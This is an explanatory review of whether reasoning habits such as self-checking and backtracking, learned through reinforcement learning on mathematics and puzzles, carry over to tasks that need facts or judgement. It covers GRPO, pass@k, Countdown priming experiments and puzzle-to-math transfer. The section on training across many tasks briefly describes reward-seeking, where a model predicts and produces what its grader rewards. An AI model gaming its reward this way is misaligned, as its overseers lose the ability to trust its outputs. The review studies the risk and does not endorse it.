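# Do reasoning habits learned on mathematics help language models where facts or judgement are missing?

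## What reasoning habits are and what it means for them to transfer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Reasoning habits (many papers call them "cognitive behaviours") are ways of working that recur in these traces, such as checking a result, dropping an approach that has failed, or naming an intermediate target. Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, because a computer program can tell right answers from wrong ones there. People then use the same models for medicine, law, history and advice. No such program exists for much of that work, and the difficulty is often that the model does not know something or that nobody can say for certain which option is best. Researchers disagree about how far habits learned on mathematics help there, partly because "transfer" can mean several things.

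### From base model to reasoning model

A base model is the model before the training under study. In the simplest case, it has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model in two main ways, and they often use both.

One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions with worked solutions and adjusts the model until it is likely to produce those solutions, word by word. If the solutions contain checks, the model learns by imitation to write checks. Distillation is SFT on solutions that a stronger model wrote.

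The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a problem and a program compares its final answer with the known one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, say 16, and each attempt receives a score relative to the group:

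score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong attempts less probable.

This procedure rewards habits only indirectly. A phrase like "let me check that" tends to become more common if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and so does a useless phrase that happens to appear in the same attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours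 that already appear in successful attempts.

The historical reference point is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same account in Nature that September. The team applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. They rewarded the resulting model, R1-Zero, equally for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and the team reported that verifying, reflecting and trying alternatives had emerged without being taught. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became frequent, which the team called an "aha moment". R1,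 the more polished model, went through more stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, reinforcement learning, further fine-tuning on reasoning and other material, and a second round of reinforcement learning. A habit in a finished model can therefore come from any of several stages of training.

The claim that the habits emerged from reinforcement learning has not held up well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found a fair amount of self-reflection, including the word "wait", before any reinforcement learning. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced that word through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models which hardly used it, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage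 points, but "wait" stayed below one occurrence in 20,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked it up when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published every stage, the word was still nearly absent at the end of pretraining. It appeared during mid-training, a later stage whose data included thinking traces, and reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13 occurrences per thousand tokens.

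The most likely explanation is that models learn the habit from training text and that reinforcement learning, under some recipes, makes it more frequent. The evidence is observational, and the models differ in more than how often they write "wait". A model can also check its work without writing "wait", although Kou and colleagues found that no other stock opener, such as "hmm" or "let me check", took its place.

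### Four habits

Gandhi and colleagues chose four habits because they depart from reasoning that runs straight from start to finish and are easy to spot. The sample lines below are invented and all address the same problem, finding two consecutive odd numbers whose product is 323.

| Habit | What the model does | Invented line of trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | Checks a result already reached against the conditions of the problem | "17 × 19 = 323, and both are odd, so that fits." |
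| Backtracking | Explicitly abandons a failing approach and tries another | "Dividing by small primes is going nowhere; I'll start from the square root instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate target before working on it | "First I need a rough size for the two numbers." |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from the desired result back to what would produce it | "For the product to end in 3, the numbers must end in 1 and 3, or in 7 and 9." |

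*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, includes rules that an automatic classifier uses to tell reasoning habits apart. Verification covers only the act of checking. If the check fails and the model changes course, that change counts as backtracking. Moving on to the next calculation does not count as backtracking, and rewriting an equation in simpler form does not count as backward chaining.

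Most studies use another language model to count reasoning habits, which is a weak point. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote before and after reinforcement learning. By the human labels, the share of sentences in which the model revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one AI judge's labels of the same sentences, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second AI judge's labels showed a rise, as the human labels did. The sample is small, but the disagreement is a reason to be wary of habit counts that no person has spot-checked.

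### Three claims that pass for one

Transfer is a change in one field caused by training in another, and it can be positive or negative. Someone who writes that mathematical reasoning "transfers to medicine" may mean any of these:

- After training on mathematics, the model checks its work more often on medical questions.
- It answers more medical questions correctly.
- It answers more of them correctly because it checks its work.

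A model can show a reasoning habit without any visible benefit. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This does not show that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mainly when it is already having trouble.

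Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to any habit. The runs where "wait" never caught on don't prove this, since those models may have checked their work in other words. Prompt formats provide a clearer example. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model, five mathematics tests under different prompt formats. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% in its own family's chat format and 0.0% in the format used for R1-Zero. Training that only gets such a model used to an awkward format will look like a large improvement in reasoning. Anyone comparing a model's scores in a new field before and after training therefore has to check whether the first score was artificially low.

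Establishing the causal claim requires changing the habit while keeping everything else the same. Two scores and a count of the habit are not enough. For example, in a study of the number game Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues taught the habit to one copy of a model and gave another copy texts of equal length without it.

### What the model may be missing

Whether a reasoning habit could help depends on why the model went wrong. Suppose a model is asked how much of a drug an 18 kg child should get in each dose, if the daily amount is 15 mg per kilogram, split into three equal doses. The question contains all the information needed to reach the answer, 90 mg. A model that gets it wrong has made a mistake in its steps, and going over them again may well reveal the mistake.

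If the question leaves out the figure of 15 mg, the model needs a domain fact, which it cannot derive from the question however long it works. It may never have encountered the fact, or it may have stored it but fail to retrieve it. If the child is already improving and the drug has unpleasant side effects, whether to treat at all is a matter of judgement, which means choosing well among options when no available check settles which is right. Real questions often require all of these at once.

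A model can have strong reasoning habits and still have patchy recall of facts. Guo and colleagues report that the finished R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and 30.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores is not a precise measure of how much better the model reasons than it recalls.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) makes a similar division in studying the gap between producing an answer and recognising a good one, which it separates into computational, factual and aesthetic versions. For many computations, checking a solution takes less work than finding one. The factual gap is between recalling a name and picking it from a list. In aesthetic matters, a model may prefer better work than it can produce, but this is hard to measure objectively. Judgement is broader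 than taste but is also hard to measure objectively, which complicates training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where they had no reliable signal, they relied on human-labelled examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### Why checking may not carry over

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Its figures are invented and come from no experiment.

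Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. If the questions are arithmetical, the model can check each answer by substituting it back. If this check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it accepts 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are right. Now suppose the questions are factual, and the model checks each answer against the same faulty memory that produced it. If this check accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, it accepts 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so 32 of the 80 accepted answers are right, which is still 40%.

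A check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. That ratio is 4.5 for the arithmetic check, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 3:1, and 1 for the memory check, which leaves them unchanged. If the model retries every rejected question and again succeeds 40% of the time, it ends with about 57 right answers in 100 in the arithmetic case and still 40 in the factual case. The 57 is probably too high, since rejected questions are probably harder than average. The trace would contain the same habit in both cases, perhaps in the same words.

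Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions and had OLMo-3 continue them. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences of an error 73.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% after error-free steps. The word therefore distinguishes errors from correct steps reasonably well.

Self-checking worked much worse on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about scans and slides and then judge their own answers. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and close to half of all their verdicts were mistaken. All six were more lenient towards their own errors than towards the other models' errors. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the question again helped little, because in 79.0% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one.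 These failures involve perception more than recall, and larger models may do better, but as in the factual case above, the model has to check its answer with the same ability that has just failed.

Greater ability does not automatically fix this. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models tend to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models build consistently on an early mistake, which makes the wrong answer harder for a checker to catch.

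The memory check in the calculation is still a worst case. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. At that stage, a model has some knowledge against which to check a recalled answer. With too little exposure to a fact, however, the models could neither recognise nor state it, and checking cannot supply a fact that a model has not learned.

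### What pass@k measures

Average accuracy shows how often a model succeeds. To ask whether it can succeed at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a given problem once in 50 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% on it, but a pass@128 of about 92%. The usual estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k of the n, picked without replacement, are not all failures:

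pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, pass@5 is 78%. Plugging the 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 67%, which is too low.

The choice of measure matters for transfer because training can raise accuracy either by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve or by bringing new problems within reach. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and found that the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models did better when k was large. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes existing solution paths more likely, while distillation can bring in new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026)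 locates the losses in problems that the base model rarely solves. This is plausible under group sampling, because if a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 72% of the time.

Other work disputes the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes some of the base models' success to correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read their base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. This doesn't show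 whether the same holds on harder tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) adds that pass@k ignores reliability, since one correct answer in a thousand attempts counts as much as a thousand correct answers.

Lucky guesses are a much bigger problem outside mathematics. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@16 of 99%, so a high pass@k on a multiple-choice medical or legal exam is almost no evidence of ability unless somebody also examines the reasoning.

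## The number game Countdown: how training strengthens some habits and not others

Countdown is a number puzzle from a television game show. The player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, and guessing rarely works. Gandhi and colleagues used it to test whether reasoning habits cause a model to improve under reinforcement learning or merely accompany the improvement. They put four habits into a model that lacked them, and found that further training strengthened two and weakened the other two.

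### A puzzle that needs no facts

In their example the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Their solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. (If the rules let the player leave a number out, 25 + 4 + 3 also works.)

An invented attempt that uses all four numbers illustrates each habit. The model starts from the target and rewrites 32 as 8 × 4 (backward chaining), then tries to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 (subgoal setting). It subtracts 25 from 30 to get 5, multiplies by 3 to get 15, and checks the result against 8 (verification). Because 15 is not 8, it returns to 5 (backtracking), adds 3 instead to get 8, and checks that 8 × 4 is 32 (verification again).

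There are 7,680 ways to write an expression that uses four different numbers once each: five ways to place the brackets, 24 orders for the numbers and 64 choices of three operations. Many of these expressions are equivalent, and testing any one takes three small calculations. A player who keeps trying expressions and checking the results therefore has a good chance of success.

Gandhi and colleagues chose the game partly for this limited search space and partly because success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge, which could have blurred the results. The solver needs only the question and basic arithmetic, and arithmetic is also enough to check the answer. This makes for a clean experiment, but one that can only show that habits matter where factual knowledge does not. Whether they help when a model lacks information about a drug's side effects, or has to choose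 between two defensible treatments, remains untested.

### The same training, different results

The experiment began with two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. Both received the same reinforcement learning, 250 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimization). Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1, regardless of how the model reasoned.

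Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

The team asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the distinct occurrences of each habit in each trace, using a separate question with examples for each of the four habits. By this count, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of any of the four habits throughout. Even before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times as large. The larger Llama generally showed more of the habits than the small one, but it still seldom backtracked.

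These counts deserve some caution, given how far AI judges disagreed in the work of Kou and colleagues. They also miss habits that the model doesn't write out. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it hit the target. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but a count of explicit checks would fall.

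### Putting the habits into Llama

Qwen and Llama differ in more than their habits, including the text they were trained on, so comparing them cannot by itself show what caused their different results. To test whether the habits were the cause, Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, work through 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only the habits they specified. They then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 of these traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming.

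One set of traces contained all four habits, another contained only backtracking, and three more paired backtracking with one other habit. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One left the space for reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the traces with all four habits. The last set contained all four habits, but every attempt in it ended in a wrong answer.

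| Priming text | Llama's result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens of matched length | About 30–35% |
| Backtracking, alone or with one other habit | Substantial improvement |
| All four habits | Similar to Qwen's result or better |
| All four habits, wrong solutions only | The same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder control makes it unlikely that Llama improved just because it had learned to write more. Llama is also unlikely to have improved by copying Claude's correct answers, because priming with wrong solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones. Wrong solutions can still help because priming gives the model a way of searching, and the reward then reinforces the searches that reach the target. Empty priming also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had started with.

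These controls don't isolate the effect of the four habits, because the placeholders also lacked the worked arithmetic and sensible sentences about Countdown that Claude's traces contained. A better control would be ordinary reasoning that runs straight from start to finish.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The team searched OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, for a set of documents that showed the habits and a control set that hardly did. Backtracking and verification were uncommon in a random sample of 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection, even though both are mathematical. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. The team continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, each of 8.3 million tokens, and then trained it on Countdown as before. Llama reached a level comparable to Qwen's with the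 habit-rich set but improved only a little with the control set.

This is the more relevant result for transfer, because the habits came from general mathematical text and helped in a number game. They helped only after reinforcement learning on the game itself, so the model did not apply a finished skill to a new field. The comparison is also imperfect because the two sets began as different documents. Qwen, the rewriting model, was told to include the habits in only one set, so it may have added some of its general way of reasoning along with them.

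Together, the experiments make a good case that the habits caused Llama to gain more from training. Gandhi and colleagues go further in places and call the habits necessary for making use of longer reasoning. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because some models in the work of Kou and colleagues improved without writing "wait", and nobody has shown that they all checked their work in some other way.

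### The habits do not come as a bundle

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, each of the weakened habits persisted through training when the priming traces had paired it only with backtracking. Whether training keeps a habit therefore depends on which other habits the model has.

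The paper doesn't establish why. The habits may substitute for each other. A model that tests each result against the target can work by trial and error, so planning backwards from 32 would help it less. Planning may help more when a model has learned to backtrack but not to verify. The length limit may also matter, since responses could run to only 1,024 tokens and a long plan leaves less room for trying things.

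The four habits should be considered separately, because their total count could stay the same while verification doubled and subgoal setting disappeared. The experiment also cannot rank them, because every priming set that contained any habit contained backtracking, so no model was primed with verification alone. A habit that fades in Countdown may still be valuable elsewhere. Setting subgoals helps a little in a puzzle with three operations, but probably helps much more in a long proof.

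Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to depend heavily on the task, and they ask which ones would matter in coding or creative writing. They also mention habits they did not study, including recognising what one already knows. When a question depends on a fact the model lacks, that habit might matter more than any of the four they studied, since a model that detects the gap can look the fact up or decline to answer.

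### How much backtracking is enough

The same habit can help more in one task than in another. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) primed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on traces written by a search program, which let them set exactly how many wrong turns each trace took before it reached the solution. They did this for Countdown, Sudoku, and Arc 1D, in which the model has to infer a rule that transforms one row of cells into another. They then trained the primed model on the same puzzle with reinforcement learning.

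| Puzzle | Accuracy before training | Best number of backtracks in the traces | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The Countdown row includes a control that the priming experiment lacked, since traces with no backtracks still contain sound, relevant arithmetic. Adding a single wrong turn and recovery raised final accuracy from 38.9% to 69.7%. In Arc 1D, by contrast, accuracy fell as the number of backtracks rose. In Sudoku, training with five backtracks went better than training with one or ten.

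Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles, with more possibilities to search, need more backtracking. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three puzzles and one small model, which performed almost equally badly on all three before training. A safer conclusion is that the right amount of backtracking depends on the task and can be zero. Training a model on examples that backtrack as often as suits Sudoku would make it worse at Arc 1D, even though a program can check the answers to both.

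The researchers also tested what the traces have to get right. On Countdown, they primed the model with long traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, sorted into those with a correct answer, those with a wrong one and those with no readable answer. All three versions reached similar performance during reinforcement learning, which agrees with the earlier result on wrong solutions. But when the researchers shuffled the search program's traces, so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, final accuracy was 0.0% on all three puzzles. Reasoning that ends in a mistake can still teach a model how to search, provided it is about the puzzle it accompanies.

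They found that priming on short traces that showed hardly any of the habits improved results in six of eight puzzles, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The exceptions were Sudoku and Countdown. This appears to contradict Gandhi and colleagues, but there is no conflict on Countdown, the game both teams studied. In some of the other puzzles, such as working out the rule behind a list of numbers, the trained model went straight to an answer and its responses became shorter. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model without making it write out a search.

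### How an unrewarded habit spreads

The reward in these experiments did not score checking or backtracking, yet training changed how often each occurred. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Here the population is all the responses a model might write, and a training step makes some more common and others rarer.

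Give each response a score *s*, which is 1 if it contains the habit and 0 if it does not. The average score, *T*, is the share of responses with the habit. Let *ω* be a response's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The change in the habit's share is then:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

E stands for the average over the responses the model wrote before the step, and Cov for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term follows from the definitions. The share after the step is the average of *ω* times *s*, the share before is the average of *s*, and *ω* averages 1 because probabilities add up to 1. The difference is therefore the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of *ω* and *s*. The second term covers traits whose score can change for the same response, such as a pattern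 of activity inside the model. It is zero for a habit visible in the text, because a response that contains a check contains it whichever version of the model wrote it.

An invented example illustrates the first term. A model writes 16 equally likely responses to a puzzle, and 4 are right. A training step then makes each right response 1.3 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.9 times as likely.

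| Where the habit appears | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of the 4 right responses, 3 of the 12 wrong ones | 37.5% | 41.3% |
| 1 of the 4 right responses, 3 of the 12 wrong ones | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 of the 4 right responses, 9 of the 12 wrong ones | 62.5% | 58.8% |
| None of the 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first habit becomes more common with training because it appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones, and the reverse is true of the third. The last row shows an extreme version of Llama's situation before priming. The habit is absent, so training cannot select it.

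The calculation doesn't test whether the habit caused the success. Soubki and colleagues compare this with a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and spotted coats. They call traits that spread in this way hitchhikers. A useless phrase can be a hitchhiker too, so the rise of verification in Countdown would be weak evidence on its own that verification helps, and the causal evidence comes from the priming experiments.

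The team first tested the equation in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. Traits rose or fell depending on whether they correlated with reward, and a trait that no response showed stayed at zero. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended with almost no tendency to follow them. When they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed nearly every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. The change calculated from the equation was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the hint always decides the answer.

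The hint experiment is directly relevant to transfer, although it did not involve reasoning habits. Following the hint was a good policy in training whenever hints were right more often than chance, and the model kept following hints where doing so was bound to fail. Similarly, a model may learn to check its work because checking helps in mathematics, and then keep checking where it doesn't help.

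The equation holds for any change in the probabilities, whatever caused it, so saying that a habit grows when it goes together with reward assumes that the training step favours rewarded responses. It also covers only one training step at a time. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened, and say that forecasting a whole training run would need further assumptions. The relationship between a habit and success can shift as the model improves. Once a model solves nearly every puzzle, for instance, there is little variation in reward left for even a very useful habit to explain.

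### Training on many tasks at once

Countdown is a single environment, meaning one kind of task with one kind of reward, but developers train real models on many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

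Some invented figures show why. Suppose a shortcut that works only in Countdown gains 3 percentage points for every 100 training steps on that game and nothing on other games, while checking gains 1 point per 100 steps on every game. After 1,000 steps on Countdown alone, the shortcut has gained 30 points and checking 10. With the same steps spread evenly over ten games, the shortcut gains 3 points and checking still gains 10. Real gains would not add up so neatly, but training on more games would still favour checking over the shortcut.

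On this reasoning, training on varied mathematics and code should do more to spread general habits such as checking than training on a single game. Varied training can also favour worse habits. The general strategy that most concerns the researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and produces it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking could be very improbable at the start and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

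Mathematics and code offer many different tasks, but in nearly all of them a careful check can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so checking helps almost everywhere the model trains. When a model can check a recalled fact only against the memory that produced it, responses with a check may be right no more often than responses without one. In that case, the covariance between checking and being right is zero, and training on such questions would not strengthen the habit. If checking also used up space that the model needed, such training would slowly remove the habit. A model trained only on mathematics and code would rarely meet such questions, so its training would do little to stop it from checking where checking is useless.

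## Tracking the habits themselves from puzzles to mathematics and from mathematics outward

In the Countdown experiments, each model was trained and tested on the same game, so the results could not show whether a habit carries over to a field where the model had not practised it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training a model only on logic puzzles and then counting the kinds of step it took on competition mathematics. The habits appeared there and the model solved more problems, but the evidence that the habits caused the improvement is much weaker.

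### A model trained on puzzles and tested on mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had already taught it mathematics in pretraining and instruction tuning, but had not used reinforcement learning. They used four puzzles (Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies) in which the solver completes a grid under constraints, and added no mathematics of their own.

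The model initially solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The team therefore fine-tuned it on traces from a DeepSeek reasoning model, keeping only those that ended in a correct solution. They then applied GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a method related to GRPO that weights each response as a whole instead of token by token. A correct grid earned full reward, and a partly correct one earned partial reward.

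The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each.

To compare traces, the team cut each one into segments of roughly 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "suppose", "wait" and "therefore". Two AI judges labelled each of 35,000 segments with one of nine types, and the team then trained a small model to reproduce the judges' labels. The table lists the nine types and each one's share of segments after fine-tuning on puzzles.

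| Type | What happens in the segment | Share on puzzles | Share on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chooses a general approach | 5.5% | 16.7% |
| Set up | Introduces notation or auxiliary quantities | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Enumerate | Lists cases or candidates | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Hypothesise | Makes a tentative claim in order to test it | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Compute | Calculates or rearranges | 18.3% | 24.2% |
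| Check | Tests a result against the constraints | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Backtrack | Rejects a step and goes back | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| Summarise | Gathers partial results | 0.5% | 11.8% |
| Other | Filler or formatting | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The labels "check" and "backtrack" correspond to two of the four habits in the Countdown work. "Plan" overlaps with subgoal setting, and backward chaining has no label of its own.

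The team also looked for motifs, which are recurring sequences of labels. A program counts every run of 2 to 15 consecutive labels, including overlapping ones. For example, a hypothetical trace labelled plan, compute, check, compute, check, summarise contains four runs of three, including compute–check–compute and check–compute–check. A segment labelled "other" breaks the sequence, so no run spans it. The team called a run of three a recovery motif if it contained both a hypothesis and a backtrack.

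The labels are rough. The two judges agreed on 86% of segments, and the small model matched their consensus with an F1 score of 0.80 (1 would be perfect), but the paper gives no comparison with human labels. A one-line check in the middle of a long calculation can also be absorbed into the surrounding segment and go uncounted. The paper's average counts per trace imply that checks make up about 20% of the segments on mathematics, but the table gives 12.7%.

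### What carried over

Before fine-tuning on puzzles, the model wrote 2.8 segments per mathematics problem, and afterwards it wrote 19.6. Checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0 per trace, hypotheses from almost none to 2.0, and backtracks from none to 0.4. Longer traces alone don't explain the increase in checks, which rose about fortyfold while the number of segments rose sevenfold.

The habits did not carry over equally. Backtracking made up 11.3% of segments on puzzles but only 0.9% on mathematics, while planning and summarising made up larger shares on mathematics. The model may have adapted its reasoning to the subject, or it may have learned to backtrack in response to features of a puzzle grid that no algebra problem has. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

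| Stage | Hypotheses per trace | Backtracks per trace | Longest run of setting up, computing and checking | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.5% | 16% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.8% | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 3.2% | 36% |

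All figures are for OlymMATH-Hard, and both reinforcement learning runs started from the fine-tuned model.

Most of the gain in ordinary accuracy came from imitation. On the 2025 AIME, fine-tuning on puzzles raised average accuracy from 9.4% to 27.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.6%. This is a large transfer from puzzles that involve no algebra, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the starting model gave short answers, and the team had no control that taught it to write at length without the habits, so length may explain some of the gain. Gandhi and colleagues ran such a control using placeholder tokens. Second, the teacher was a DeepSeek reasoning model, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning models heavily on mathematics, so some of the habits that seemed to transfer from puzzles to mathematics may have come from mathematics.

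### How reinforcement learning suppressed the vocabulary

The "vocabulary" in the paper's title is the set of moves a model has available, such as hypothesising and backtracking. Fine-tuning supplied these moves, and ordinary reinforcement learning then made some of them rare. Hypotheses fell by about 70% and backtracks by about 80% on mathematics. Both fell by 95 to 98% on the training puzzles within 20 training steps, while the model solved more and more of the puzzles.

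At the same time, the model built longer chains from the moves it kept. The sequence check–compute–check–compute–check became 3.4 times as common on mathematics. In traces for problems the model solved both before and after reinforcement learning, the trained model usually took the same approach as before and carried it through more thoroughly.

In Countdown, by contrast, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking in the primed Llama model. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that their model learned to recognise a promising approach to each puzzle, after which trying alternatives was mostly unnecessary. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it. Their model may also have kept rejecting ideas without writing them down, as Qwen seems to have done in Countdown.

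The loss matters more in mathematics, where the first approach to a hard problem often fails. A habit can therefore carry over to a new field and then fade there because of what the model learns in the original field.

### Rewarding unusual right answers

To keep the rarer moves alive, the team ran reinforcement learning again from the fine-tuned model and paid a bonus for correct answers reached in an unusual way. They kept a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model and measured how improbable it found each token of an attempt. An attempt's surprise score is the average over its 100 most improbable tokens. An average over the whole trace would hardly vary, because most of its 25,000 or so tokens are routine. The reward is then:

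reward = usual reward + 0.1 × z

Here z is the attempt's surprise score minus the average score of correct attempts at the same puzzle, divided by the standard deviation of those scores and limited to between −2 and 2. Wrong attempts get no bonus. In an invented example, three correct attempts have surprise scores of 5.0, 5.3 and 5.9. The least surprising loses about 0.11 points and the most surprising gains about 0.13.

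The bonus restored backtracking on mathematics to its earlier level and brought hypothesising to about 60% of its earlier level. With the bonus, the model solved 36% of OlymMATH-Hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

That difference is weak evidence. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The team also reports the bonus run's results from the training step where its mathematics score was best. Across all 3,200 attempts, the two models produced 104 and 91 correct answers. The full rise from 16% to 36% is much harder to attribute to chance.

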